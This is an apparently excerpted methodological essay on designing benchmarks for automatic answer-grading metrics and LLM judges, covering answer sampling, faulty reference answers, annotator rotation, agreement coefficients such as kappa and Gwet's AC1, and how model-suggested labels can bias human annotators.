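The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers eight question sets. For six of them, they generated answers with language models, removed exact matches and paid annotators to judge the remaining 42,090. The seventh, MOCHA, came with human ratings. The eighth consists of 504 responses by *Jeopardy!* contestants on which the show's officials later reversed their ruling. One question asked for a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient. The expected answer was "laparoscope", and the officials first rejected "endoscope", then accepted it.

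The variety revealed metrics that work on only some material. For exact match, token F1 and BERTScore, agreement with people ranged from about 25% to 90% across question sets. GPT-4's agreement varied much less. Prometheus 2, a language model trained specifically to grade, did better on sentence-length answers than on short ones, where it sometimes rejected "No." because the reference was "No" without the full stop. PEDANTS, the paper's own metric, is a small classifier that predicts the question type and the applicable rule, then combines these with word overlap. Its agreement was also fairly steady, but it had the advantage of learning from the rules that the annotators followed.

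The design gave different question sets to different models, a weakness that DIVER-QA avoids. Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B answered the three sets with short answers, while Mixtral, Yi and Llama 2 70B answered the three with longer answers. If a metric does worse on the sets with longer answers, the cause could be the questions or the models.

### Choosing which answers to label

Models can generate far more answers than people can label, so the benchmark can include only some of them. A random sample is the simplest choice and the easiest to interpret. If a metric agrees with people on 85% of a random sample, it agrees with them on roughly 85% of the whole pool. But most of the sampled answers may be easy to grade, and rare failures may not appear at all.

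Bulian and colleagues removed exact matches, which almost any metric accepts, and so did Li and colleagues. This saves labels but greatly lowers prevalence. Exact match accepts 88.6% of XLNet's *SQuAD* answers, and people accept 96.7%. Among the remaining 11.4%, people accept $(96.7-88.6)/11.4$, or about 71%. For BiDAF, prevalence falls from 83% to 41% by the same calculation.

If the exact matches are all correct and the metric would have accepted them, removing them lowers its sensitivity and its agreement with people. Its specificity doesn't change, because every incorrect answer is still there. BEM agreed with people on 90.7% of the XLNet examples that weren't exact matches, and counting the exact matches as agreements would raise this to about 99%. Both figures are legitimate, but they can't be compared.

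When the aim is to compare two metrics, the most efficient choice is to label answers on which they disagree. Suppose they give different verdicts on a share $d$ of all answers, and people side with metric A on a share $q$ of those. Where the two metrics give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so A's lead in agreement is

$$d\,q - d\,(1-q) = d\,(2q-1).$$

If metrics A and B disagree on 10% of answers and A is right on 65% of these, A leads by 3 percentage points, and labels for the other 90% would add nothing to this comparison. Those labels would be needed to measure how good either metric is, because both might be wrong on many of the same answers. A third metric would also disagree with A or B, often on answers outside the labelled 10%. A benchmark for future metrics should therefore include some answers on which the current ones agree.

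Weights can undo oversampling if the researchers recorded how they sampled. They divide the pool into groups, estimate the agreement rate $a_h$ within each group $h$, and multiply it by the group's share $W_h$ of the whole pool:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h\,a_h$$

*MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of conversational agents, shows how much this can matter, although its reviewers were checking reference answers and not metrics. An automatic check had flagged 119 of 864 questions as doubtful. The first audit covered 100 questions, 70 of them deliberately chosen from those flagged. The references were correct for 69% of the audited questions, but for only 55.7% of the flagged ones. A second audit added 100 unflagged questions, and over both audits the rate for unflagged questions was 97.7%. Flagged questions are about 14% of the pool, so the weighted estimate for all 864 is $0.14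 \times 55.7 + 0.86 \times 97.7$, or about 92%. The weights have to match the set that the claim is about, and the released set left out most of the flagged questions. *MOSAIC* reports 97.8% for that set.

Weighting doesn't work for a group with no labels. If a benchmark leaves out exact matches, its results extend to all answers only if we assume that exact matches are correct. That assumption is usually safe when the labels record whether an answer matches the reference, but less safe when they record whether it is true.

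Researchers can also write the answers themselves to test for particular failures. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) did this in *GroUSE* for systems that answer from retrieved documents and cite them. They identified seven ways such an answer can fail, including irrelevant information, missing information, a wrong citation and a distorted fact. For each of nine questions, they wrote 16 small variations, making 144 tests. Seven of the 16 contain an answer that deserves full marks, and the other nine contain an error. Each test specifies which scores are acceptable. For example, one answer correctly describes the relationship between the orbits of Pluto and Neptune, then adds the tilt of Pluto's axis. A judge should lower its score for relevance but give it full marks for completeness and for faithfulness to the documents.

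GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, compared with 96% for people and 79% for Llama-3 70B. The tests also revealed problems that correlation had hidden. Prometheus 2 8x7B, a version of Mixtral 8x7B with extra training in grading, gave completeness scores that had a rank correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral. But Prometheus passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%. Illuin Technology's *GroUSE* page explains that a judge can rank answers much as GPT-4 does and still give the wrong score to a perfect answer or one with a subtle mistake.

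Muller and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover extreme cases and provide little information about answers of middling quality. There are also only nine questions, and a pass rate of 95% doesn't mean that a judge is right about 95% of ordinary answers.

| Selection | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | How often the metric agrees with people on this pool | How it handles rare failures |
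| No exact matches | How often it agrees on answers that string matching can't settle | Overall agreement, unless exact matches count as correct |
| Extra disagreements | Which of the compared metrics is better | Overall agreement, unless weighted |
| Written tests | Whether it catches a particular failure | How often that failure matters in practice |

A new benchmark should consist mainly of a random sample, plus a smaller set of disagreements or written tests that users can analyse separately.

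### DIVER-QA's selection

DIVER-QA contains every answer that its five models gave, so Balamurali and Cheng selected only the questions. They state that this selection was "not randomized". They decided which types of question they wanted from each source and took the first ones that fitted. For *SQuAD*, for example, they made sure to include questions on physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science.

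The result is diverse, but nothing about the method makes it representative, although they describe it as both. An agreement rate of 90% on the 120 TriviaQA questions wouldn't imply 90% on TriviaQA as a whole, because the first questions in a file may differ from the rest. Weights can't correct this, since nobody knows each question's chance of being chosen. The overall figures, which give the five sources equal weight, are similarly limited because a different set of sources could change both the scores and the order of the metrics.

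Comparisons between metrics on these 3,000 answers are still valid because every metric graded the same answers. Whether the better metric would also do better on other questions is a matter of judgment, though the spread over five sources makes this more plausible. Random selection within each type would have given the same variety and also allowed estimates for the sources. Ho and colleagues did nearly this when they assembled their larger pool. They sorted questions by answer type, kept every question of any type with fewer than 100, and sampled the other types at random.

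### Overlap with a metric's training data

BEM, which was trained on labelled *SQuAD* answers, has an F1 of 0.985 on the *SQuAD* part of DIVER-QA. This is its highest F1 on any of the five sources, and Balamurali and Cheng attribute it to that training.

BEM was trained on *SQuAD* data, but its high score on *SQuAD* doesn't prove that this overlap helped. A metric that accepts every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$ of correct answers, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. With a prevalence of 97%, that is 0.985. According to the paper, MCC is uninformative on the *SQuAD* part because the verdicts hardly vary, which suggests that nearly all the answers are correct. BEM may have scored well simply because there were few incorrect answers to reject. A better test would use a sample with enough incorrect answers and check whether BEM's lead over metrics not trained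 on *SQuAD* is larger on *SQuAD* than elsewhere.

The effect of the overlap also depends on how close it is. The paper doesn't specify whether its questions come from the training portion of *SQuAD*, which is where BEM's training answers came from. If they do, BEM may have been trained on the same questions with the same references, rather than only on similar ones. There is some evidence that BEM works on other material. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 of its ratings on another question set, again without exact matches, and agreed with 87% of them. But those answers were also short spans from a text.

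The paper's own metric, NLI+lex, has an overlap too. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights that combine its two signals on 5,000 separate questions from HotpotQA, another of the five sources. They argue that this hardly matters because the fitted part takes only the two signals as input, not the text. The results support them, since plain NLI, which has no fitted weights, has an MCC of 0.654 on DIVER-QA, compared with 0.660 for NLI+lex. Even if the overlap caused the whole difference, its effect would be tiny.

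Any benchmark should include at least one question set that none of the tested metrics trained on, and report results for each set separately. For BEM and NLI+lex, the best candidates in DIVER-QA are MedQA and TriviaQA. AdversarialQA is less suitable because its questions are about SQuAD passages. Usually, only the developer of an LLM judge can check whether it trained on a given set. Having memorised a question and its reference answer helps a judge little, since the prompt already contains both. Having seen the human labels would help it much more.

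### Faulty reference answers

Recent audits have found a surprising number of wrong, ambiguous and outdated references in question sets. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave samples from 15 benchmarks to several strong models and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong references. One question they cite is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", from SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to *SQuAD*. Their error counts are lower bounds, because they didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference.

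Other audits covered narrower problems. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one author checked 100 TriviaQA references against online sources. *A²Search* (2025) automatically estimated how often models found a different answer with enough supporting evidence. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports how many questions are ambiguous in TriviaQA and in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

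| Question set | Problem counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Bad question or wrong reference | 72 of 250 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Bad question or wrong reference | 90 of 250 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| DROP | Bad question or wrong reference | 47 of 250 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| HotpotQA | Valid alternative answer | 11.1% | *A²Search* |
| TriviaQA | Valid alternative answer | 7.0% | *A²Search* |
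| TriviaQA | Ambiguous question | about 16% | *The Role of Ambiguity* |
| TriviaQA | Wrong reference | 3 of 100 | *Evaluating Persistent Calibration* |
| Natural Questions | Valid alternative answer | 12.7% | *A²Search* |
| Natural Questions | Ambiguous question | over 50% | *The Role of Ambiguity* |

The figures for a single set differ so much because they cover different kinds of problems. A question can have two possible readings even if models only ever choose one. Most of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues removed from the three reading-comprehension sets were too open-ended for anyone to list all the acceptable answers, and few had a plainly wrong reference answer.

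Even a low rate of faulty references can matter, because they are concentrated among answers marked incorrect. Half of the TriviaQA audit covered 25 questions that a model had answered correctly and 25 that it had answered incorrectly. All three wrong references were in the incorrect group, where they made up 12% of the references. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the HotpotQA sample, about 91% of the models' apparent errors disappeared. Incorrect answers are scarce in most benchmarks, so a few bad references can distort specificity considerably.

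A benchmark's designers can delete such questions, repair them or keep them. One of the *Jeopardy!* cases shows how the choice affects the label. The question was about a capital city about which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote an encyclopedia entry in the 19th century. The reference answer was "Moscow", but a contestant said "Saint Petersburg". The officials eventually accepted this, because Saint Petersburg was Russia's capital until 1918.

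- If the designers delete the question, the labels describe how metrics perform on clean questions only.
- If they add "Saint Petersburg" as a second reference, the label changes from "incorrect" to "correct", and it now reflects what the designers believe to be true.
- If they keep the question as it is, the label stays "incorrect", and it means only that the answer doesn't match the stored one.

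Deleting a question is the usual choice and takes the least work. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed questions whose answers change over time. Repairing a question takes more work because annotators have to judge every candidate answer to it again. It can also change how metrics compare. When Bulian and colleagues used all the available references for each *SQuAD* question instead of one, XLNet's score rose by 7.5 points under token F1 but by 3.9 under BEM. Extra references make the most difference to metrics that can't recognise a paraphrase.

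Keeping faulty questions is reasonable if the designers measure how many there are. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a multiple-choice test on British public health guidance, did this. Reviewers checked a random sample of 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% of the whole test was ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%). Most of these questions had two equally good options, so a model would still often pick the one marked correct, and the highest realistic score was about 97%. If annotators label whether answers are true, faulty questions put a similar ceiling on any metric that relies on the reference answer. This ceiling doesn't apply if annotators label whether answers match the reference, because a metric that relies on a wrong reference will then agree with their labels.

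In two of their 16 test types, Muller and colleagues deliberately put an absurd fact into the documents, and a judge should give full marks to an answer that repeats it. According to Illuin Technology, Llama-3 70B performed worst on one of these two types.

The separate box suggested earlier for faulty references lets users leave those rows out. Designers can also add a column for the repaired reference, with its own human label and the date of the check, so that users can calculate results with either version.

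## How are the labels collected, and what does agreement among annotators show?

Once researchers have a guideline and a set of answers, they need people to label the answers and a way to check the labels' quality. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) documents this stage unusually well. It introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items for testing LLM judges. Each item pairs a long text with one requirement, and the annotator decides whether the text meets it. The texts are research reports and logs of coding agents, far longer than anything in DIVER-QA, but the task is similar because annotators in both compare a fixed text with a written standard and answer yes or no.

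Peng and colleagues gave a pilot set to nine candidate teams of professional annotators, four for the reports and five for the coding logs. They kept the most accurate team in each area, and both teams labelled over 90% of the pilot set correctly. They then reviewed the pilot errors with these teams and clarified the guideline wherever the same difficulty recurred. The hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled the whole benchmark without seeing the other group's labels. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items. The researchers rechecked each of the remaining 235 or so against the text before choosing a final label.

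The work took about 500 hours. At the $49 an hour that Peng and colleagues assume for skilled US annotators, that time is worth about $24,500. Each item has two labels, so each label took roughly six minutes on average, worth about $5.

### From pilot to final label

The pilot helps find faults in the guideline while they are still easy to fix. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for critical failures in step-by-step instructions. Their agreement in the pilot was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so the researchers added examples to the training material that separated critical failures from harmless variations. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of guidelines from major language-processing venues in which 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, including ambiguous definitions and edge cases without a rule.

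Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe a pilot that is easy to copy. For each of seven labelling tasks, all ten annotators labelled about 50 items and sent in their questions. The researchers gave everyone the same written answers and revised the guideline accordingly. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advisers, has two extra annotators label part of the data with the finished guideline as a check. If they agree with the original annotators, the guideline probably works for people who didn't help refine it.

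After the pilot, new annotators should practise on a few training items whose labels come with explanations. These should include hard cases, such as hedged answers, partial lists and rounded numbers, because annotators need little practice with exact matches. Researchers can also mix a few items with known labels into the real work to detect when an annotator gets tired or starts clicking through.

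Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Someone who expects Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do better than Phi-3-mini may rate the same sentence higher if they think Claude wrote it. For *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on agent memory, annotators therefore saw only anonymised answers. Annotators can still recognise a model by its style. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) put research reports into one format to hide their origin from the experts who ranked them. But the experts tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic scores did, and Hwang and colleagues suspect the reformatting was partly responsible. With short answers, it is safer to remove the model's name without changing the text.

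The order of the answers should be random, so that annotators' fatigue and changing standards affect all models equally. With full shuffling, however, the annotator has to reread the question and the reference for every answer. A reasonable compromise is to shuffle the questions, show all the answers to one question together, and randomize their order within the question.

Annotators should vote before they see anyone else's vote. RuVerBench's guideline also forbids them to consult an LLM judge's prediction. Researchers should calculate agreement from these first votes, because people who have discussed an answer will mostly agree, whatever they thought at first.

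Disagreements then go to a majority vote or to discussion. Discussion works well when one person has missed something in the text, as often happens with a coding log of 50,000 tokens, but a confident annotator can talk the others into a mistake. A majority vote avoids that and needs no meeting. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents handle risk, combines the two. Its annotators were unanimous on 165 items, reached a majority on 67 and tied on 11, and reviewers settled what remained. The researchers stored the final labels separately from the individual ones, so others can see how much the annotators disagreed on each item.

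### Who should do the labelling?

Most people can tell whether "Katherine Mulgrew" matches "Kate Mulgrew", but fewer can tell whether two descriptions of a drug's mechanism match. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, reports that combined labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks, while fields such as law often need experts.

Expert annotators are expensive, and they still disagree. Hwang and colleagues paid five experts, four of them with doctorates, an average of $31 an hour. Each expert took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports, which cost about $25. On pairs of reports, two experts gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, partly because a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. Giving half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%. The experts also had different priorities, and some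 cared far more about citations than others. A reference answer leaves annotators much less room to apply their own priorities, which is one reason agreement is so much higher for DIVER-QA.

Ke and colleagues also used professional annotators, and paid $4,078 for five labels on each of 10,500 items, or about 8 cents per label. Reading time accounts for most of the difference from RuVerBench's $5. Yotkova and colleagues needed 14 seconds per label. At that rate, DIVER-QA's 9,000 votes would take 35 hours, though the medical questions would probably take longer.

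| Annotators | Cost | Known or likely problems |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Low | May lack the vocabulary for specialist questions |
| Authors and colleagues | No extra wages, but little time to spare | Know which result would be welcome |
| Crowdworkers | Low, often a flat rate per item | Flat rates reward speed over care |
| Professional annotators | From about 8 cents a label for Ke and colleagues to $5 for RuVerBench | Teams vary, so a pilot has to select them |
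| Subject experts | $31 an hour for Hwang and colleagues | Apply personal standards, and may share the blind spots of their field |

People close to a project aren't necessarily more accurate than hired annotators. Peng and colleagues compared the labels from hired annotators and an internal group with the final labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On the coding logs, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2. On the research reports, the two groups were within two points of each other.

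### How people labelled DIVER-QA

Balamurali and Cheng used five annotators: three graduate students in computer science and two high-school students. They considered the task easy enough to need no expertise. An answer matched the reference if it conveyed the same message in other words or identified the right name, place or number. The paper doesn't mention a pilot, training items, random order or hidden model names.

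They divided the 3,000 answers into five parts, one for each question set, and assigned three annotators to each part.

| Part | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| 2 | yes | | | yes | yes |
| 3 | | yes | yes | yes | |
| 4 | yes | | | yes | yes |
| 5 | | yes | yes | | yes |

Balamurali and Cheng describe each annotator's combination of parts as unique, but annotators 2 and 3 both labelled parts 1, 3 and 5. Annotators 1, 4 and 5 labelled parts 2 and 4, so the annotators changed along with the questions. If annotators 2 and 3 were both lenient about missing detail, they would outvote the third person on the 1,800 answers in parts 1, 3 and 5 and have no influence on the other 1,200. A metric might then seem too strict on some question sets and fine on others, although only the annotators' standards had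 changed.

Every pair of annotators shares at least one part, so the two high-school students, whichever annotators they were, cast two of the three votes on at least one whole question set. If that set was MedQA, the medical one, its labels depend heavily on the assumption that annotators needed no expertise.

Balamurali and Cheng could have rotated the annotators better without giving them extra work. Five annotators can form ten trios, so each question set could have been cut into ten blocks of 12 questions, with each block given to a different trio. Every annotator belongs to six of the ten trios, so each would have judged 72 questions from every set, or 360 in all. With five answers to each question, that comes to 1,800 answers, the same number each annotator actually judged. Any two annotators would also have had 180 answers in common in every set, enough to see whether one was stricter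 than the other.

The annotators agreed closely. Balamurali and Cheng report how often each pair of annotators agreed on each model's answers. When three people vote yes or no and one dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, so the number of split votes can be calculated from the pair figures. The annotators split on 124 of the 3,000 answers, or 4.1%. Parts 4 and 5 account for 94 of these splits, and part 3 for only two. Parts 4 and 5 may be harder to grade, but a different trio graded each of parts 3, 4 and 5, so the difference may also be partly due to the annotators.

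Most of the third votes changed nothing, because a third vote can't alter the majority when the first two agree. On average, two annotators differed on about 83 of the 3,000 answers. Collecting a third vote only for those would have produced the same labels with about 6,100 votes instead of 9,000. Three votes on every answer do give a better measure of agreement, so a sensible plan is to collect three votes on a random sample of answers and two on the rest, adding a third only where the first two disagree.

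### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, $P_o$, is the share of answers on which two annotators give the same vote. As with metrics, it flatters anyone who accepts nearly everything, since two such annotators will mostly agree even without reading the answers. Most other coefficients subtract an expected agreement $P_e$ and rescale the result so that perfect agreement is 1:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

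They differ mainly in how they define $P_e$.

**Cohen's kappa** is for two annotators. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the answers, and their votes are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on

$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Suppose two annotators each accept 70% of the answers and they agree on 95%. Then the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.58 and kappa is 0.88. If each accepts 95% of the answers and they still agree on 95%, $P_e$ rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.47.

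**Fleiss' kappa** is for any fixed number of votes per answer. $P_o$ becomes the average share of annotator pairs that agree, which with three votes is 1 for a unanimous answer and 1/3 for a split one. All the votes together give a single acceptance rate $p$, and

$$P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. With observed disagreement $D_o = 1 - P_o$ and expected disagreement $D_e$,

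$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{M}{M-1}\,2p(1-p),$$

where $M$ is the total number of votes. (This form of $D_e$ is for yes/no votes with none missing.) James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators, but the formula is really that of Fleiss' kappa with a small-sample correction, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement*. With thousands of votes the correction is negligible. Alpha's practical advantage is that it also works when some votes are missing.

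**Gwet's AC1** has the same general form as kappa but uses a different expected agreement. For yes/no votes it is

$$P_e = 2p(1-p).$$

AC1's estimate of chance agreement is largest, at 0.5, when annotators accept half the answers, and it shrinks towards 0 as they accept nearly all or nearly none. AC1 therefore stays high when such lopsided labels lower kappa.

Papers often describe these numbers with Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries are arbitrary. The words also can't mean the same thing for every coefficient, since AC1 and kappa can differ enormously on the same votes.

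### When nearly every answer is correct

In an extreme case from DIVER-QA's second part, probably *SQuAD*, two annotators accepted all 120 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the third rejected one. The third therefore agreed with each of the others on 119 of 120 answers, or 99.2%. But the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is $1 \times 119/120 + 0 \times 1/120$, which is also 99.2%, so Cohen's kappa for either pair is exactly 0.

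| Measure | Value for these two annotators |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 99.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.004 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.992 |

The paper reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between two sets of yes/no votes, which is also 0 here. It lists an MCC of 0 even for the two annotators who agreed on all 120 answers, because a correlation is strictly undefined when the votes don't vary. For the Llama-3-8B answers in the same part, two annotators each rejected only one answer, and because it was the same one, their MCC is 1, the highest value in that part, rather than 0, the lowest.

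*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a paper on tracking AI harms through social media, also reports a kappa of 0.000 where one annotator chose the common class every time. It reports percent agreement and AC1 alongside kappa.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest always using AC1. Their main evidence comes from three people who classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues regard the kappa as misleading, but their published counts suggest otherwise. One person never chose "community", another chose it four times and the third six times. All three agreed on 48 trials, so those ten choices fell on the other nine, and only one trial was called "community" by two people. The low kappa reflects how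 little they agreed about the rarer class, which the high AC1 obscures.

Menzner and Leidner point out another problem: AC1 can be positive even when votes are unrelated. If two annotators each accept 95% of answers at random, without reading them, they will agree on 90.5%. Kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is 0.90. A high AC1 therefore doesn't prove that the annotators read the answers.

The high agreement in DIVER-QA's second part, which Balamurali and Cheng take as confirmation of consensus, is agreement that the answers are correct. The two annotators never both rejected the same answer, so the Claude votes contain no evidence that they would recognise the same incorrect answer, an ability that a metric's specificity depends on.

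The most informative thing to report in such cases is the table of counts itself: 119 answers that both accepted, one that only one of them accepted, and none that both rejected. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and publishing it with percent agreement, prevalence and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest looking at agreement on each class separately. If both annotators accept $a$ answers, both reject $d$, and they differ on $b$, these are

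$$\text{agreement on "yes"} = \frac{2a}{2a+b}, \qquad \text{agreement on "no"} = \frac{2d}{2d+b}.$$

Here they are 99.6% and 0%, and the 0% comes from a single vote. Pooling the answers of all five models before calculating anything helps, because 600 answers will contain more rejections than 120. James also recommends confidence intervals. In the clinical trial example, the interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, which would have made the problem obvious. If there are still too few incorrect answers, researchers can give the same annotators an extra batch that contains many, and use it only to measure agreement.

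Reporting a second agreement coefficient doesn't always add information. PABAK, a variant of kappa, fixes chance agreement $P_e$ at 0.5, so for yes/no votes it equals $2P_o - 1$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement and a mean PABAK of 0.853, but these are the same result on two scales.

### Shared mistakes

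Agreement measures consistency, and James stresses that annotators can be consistently wrong. For instance, the guideline may be oversimplified, or a tight deadline may push everyone towards the same shortcut. A majority vote can correct mistakes only if annotators make them independently.

Suppose each of three annotators gives the wrong vote on 5% of answers, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

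$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

That is about 0.7%, or 22 wrong labels in 3,000 in place of 150. Five votes would reduce it to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three annotators mislabel the same 4% of answers, perhaps because those answers look right to anyone without medical training. On the remaining answers, each annotator errs independently 1% of the time. Each annotator is still wrong on about 5% of answers, but the majority is now wrong on 4%, so voting helps little. Two annotators now agree on 98.1% of answers, compared with 90.5% when all errors were independent, even though the majority labels are worse.

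DIVER-QA's average pairwise agreement of 97.2% is compatible with independent or shared errors. If all the errors were independent, the 124 split votes would imply that each annotator was wrong about 1.4% of the time and the majority was wrong on only about two of the 3,000 answers. But that calculation misses any answer on which all three made the same mistake, because it looks like one they all got right. Finding such mistakes requires someone else, preferably with more time or expertise, to check a random sample that includes unanimous answers. The RuVerBench researchers rechecked every disagreement, but this would miss any item that both groups got wrong.

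### Answers without a single right label

Some disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task rather than from annotators' mistakes. Ke and colleagues still found large differences in agreement between tasks after they ran a pilot and revised their guidelines. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 classes but only 0.39 for a yes/no judgment about the privacy of medical information. They attribute the remaining disagreement to real ambiguity in the tasks. Grading against a reference is usually closer to the billing task, but grading the list of professions for Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton is closer to the privacy task until the guideline has a rule about lists.

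*AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because several labels were defensible. This gives cleaner labels but removes the kind of cases that a metric will be used to grade in practice. Keeping these cases, along with every annotator's vote, is more useful because anyone can then report a metric's results separately for unanimous and split answers, and treat an error on a 2–1 vote as less serious.

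Even without the individual votes, the number of split votes limits how much of a metric's disagreement with the human labels can be explained by ambiguous answers. NLI+lex disagrees with the human label on 465 of DIVER-QA's answers (15.5%). The annotators were split on at most 124 of these, so the metric disagreed with all three annotators on at least 341.

### Label errors as a ceiling

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a metric that gives the right verdict on every answer will agree with only 95% of the labels. A metric can score higher only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

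The ceiling on specificity can be much lower. Take 1,000 answers of which 900 are really correct and 100 incorrect, and suppose that annotators mislabel 2% of each group. They reject 18 correct answers and accept two incorrect ones. A perfect metric would then produce this table:

| | Label: correct | Label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect metric accepts | 882 | 18 |
| Perfect metric rejects | 2 | 98 |

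Its measured sensitivity is 99.8%, but its specificity is 98 out of 116, or 84%. As with faulty references, most of the distortion comes from correct answers mislabelled as incorrect, because few answers have that label. Here there are 18 such errors. On a benchmark with high prevalence, researchers should therefore check the answers labelled incorrect first, and also check a random sample of the others to estimate both error rates.

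A metric can legitimately agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not a ceiling for the metric. If two people each make independent errors on 5% of answers, they agree with each other on 90.5%, while a perfect metric agrees with each of them on 95%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a language-model pipeline agreed with individual experts 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% among the experts. This is the pattern one would expect if the pipeline made fewer random errors than the experts, though it doesn't necessarily mean the pipeline was better at the task.

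It is fairer to compare a metric with people who are scored in the same way. Peng and colleagues scored their two groups of annotators against the final labels, and the average balanced accuracies were 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding logs. The best LLM judges scored 94.7 and 89.4. This comparison favours the annotators, because wherever the two groups agreed, their shared label became the final one. *How2Everything* avoids most of this bias by comparing each annotator only with the others. Its annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, and the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with the human majority 83.0% of the time.

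### Help from language models

People tend not to correct a language model's labelling mistakes, which is a reason not to have a model label all 3,000 answers first, even though it would take only minutes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 annotations, some of them with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its F1 on some classes rose by as much as 0.56. The tasks were subjective, and a reference answer should make people less suggestible. Still, *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that a model's wrong labels can make human annotators less accurate.

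Experts are somewhat less likely to defer to an LLM judge when the question is about their own research. Hwang and colleagues showed experts the cases where a judge had disagreed with them about relevance. Experts working near their field switched to the judge's answer more often than those assessing replies to questions about their own research.

This influence is especially harmful in a benchmark of metrics because the model that suggests the labels may be closely related to a judge that the benchmark will test. Suppose an LLM judge is wrong on 10% of answers, and annotators who see its verdicts leave 60% of those errors uncorrected but make no others. The judge then agrees with 96% of the labels. Another metric that is wrong on an unrelated 10% of answers agrees with only about 85%. The benchmark would score the judge about 11 points higher, even though the two metrics are equally accurate.

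The model does less harm if it is used after people have voted, to find labels to recheck. Even then, if reviewers recheck only the labels that differ from the model's, every correction moves the labels closer to the model's. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match, and they shouldn't know which verdicts came from the model and which from people. Using a model from a different family than the judges under test also helps.

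*Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a test for whether a model can replace a human annotator, which compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. Passing might justify using the model to label data for other purposes, but not for this kind of benchmark, because a benchmark labelled by one model can only measure how closely other metrics agree with that model.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower role for the model, in which people decide what a good answer must contain and the model only matches equivalent statements across many responses. This division of labour is sensible for long reports, but not for a benchmark like DIVER-QA, which tests the ability to decide whether two statements are equivalent. There, unsupervised software should at most merge answers that are identical character for character,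 so that annotators judge each distinct answer once.

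## How is a metric scored against the labels, answer by answer?

Researchers can compare a metric's verdict on each answer with the answer's human label and count the true accepts, false accepts, false rejects and true rejects. Papers usually reduce these counts to one or more summary measures, and every measure leaves out something that can change which metric looks best. The figures Balamurali and Cheng published for DIVER-QA are enough for readers to calculate the four counts and check what the summaries leave out.

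### Accuracy, F1 and MCC

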